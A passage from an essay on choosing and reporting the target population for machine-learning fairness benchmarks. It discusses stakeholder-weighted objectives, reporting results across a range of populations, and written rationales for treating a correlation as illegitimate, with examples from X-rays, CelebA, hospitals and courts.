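Lopez-Paz and colleagues report no trial of the full scheme. Outside researchers had already used parts of it, for instance by testing how well commercial programs guess gender from pictures of Black women. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes a related exercise with participants from Kiva, an online lending platform. Most struggled to name indicators of fairness, because people define it differently, and to say how to measure it. One participant said, "We probably need a perspective, like a framework, for thinking about fairness." People may need a lot of help before they can turn a concern into a test.

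*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) instead writes the benefits and harms to each party directly into the objective. This suits cases where the parties agree about the population but disagree about whose losses matter most. Someone still has to estimate the benefits and harms and decide how much weight to give each party.

### Results across a range of targets

A simpler remedy is to report performance for several populations instead of one, as Makar and D'Amour did with X-rays and Eastwood and colleagues did with coloured digits.

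Such a report can show where one model becomes a better choice than another, such as the 75% break-even point between models A and B in the invented pneumonia example. A hospital that knows its own patients can use that figure without accepting the researchers' view of which population matters.

Someone still has to choose the ends of the range and what varies along it, such as the link between sex and pneumonia or the type of scanner. A hospital also can't determine from a table of accuracies whether to give up some accuracy for equal error rates.

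### A written reason

Researchers could also write down why they treat a correlation as illegitimate. For CelebA, they might write: "We want a hair-colour classifier to work about equally well for men and women. We therefore give blond men as much weight as any other group, although they make up about 1% of the photographs. We do not expect the classifier to be used on a population in which hair colour and gender are unrelated." A reader who cares only about average accuracy would then know that the benchmark does not suit their purpose.

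For a court, the statement would need to separate facts from values. If the reason is unequal policing, it should cite an estimate of how many reoffenders the police catch in each group. If the reason is past injustice, it should say why defendants should not bear the consequences and who decided this.

Fazelpour and Danks ask developers to be explicit about the values in their systems, including what they optimise. Jones and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that machine learning may need standard research protocols and reporting guidelines like those for clinical trials. Some researchers, such as Creager and colleagues and De-Arteaga and colleagues, have come close to this kind of reporting without a standard form.

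Authors who must state a reason can still give a bad one, and the statement could become a stock phrase copied from one paper to the next. The requirement also does not settle who has the authority to decide. A researcher can choose the target for a benchmark, but it is much less clear that they should choose it for a court or a hospital.
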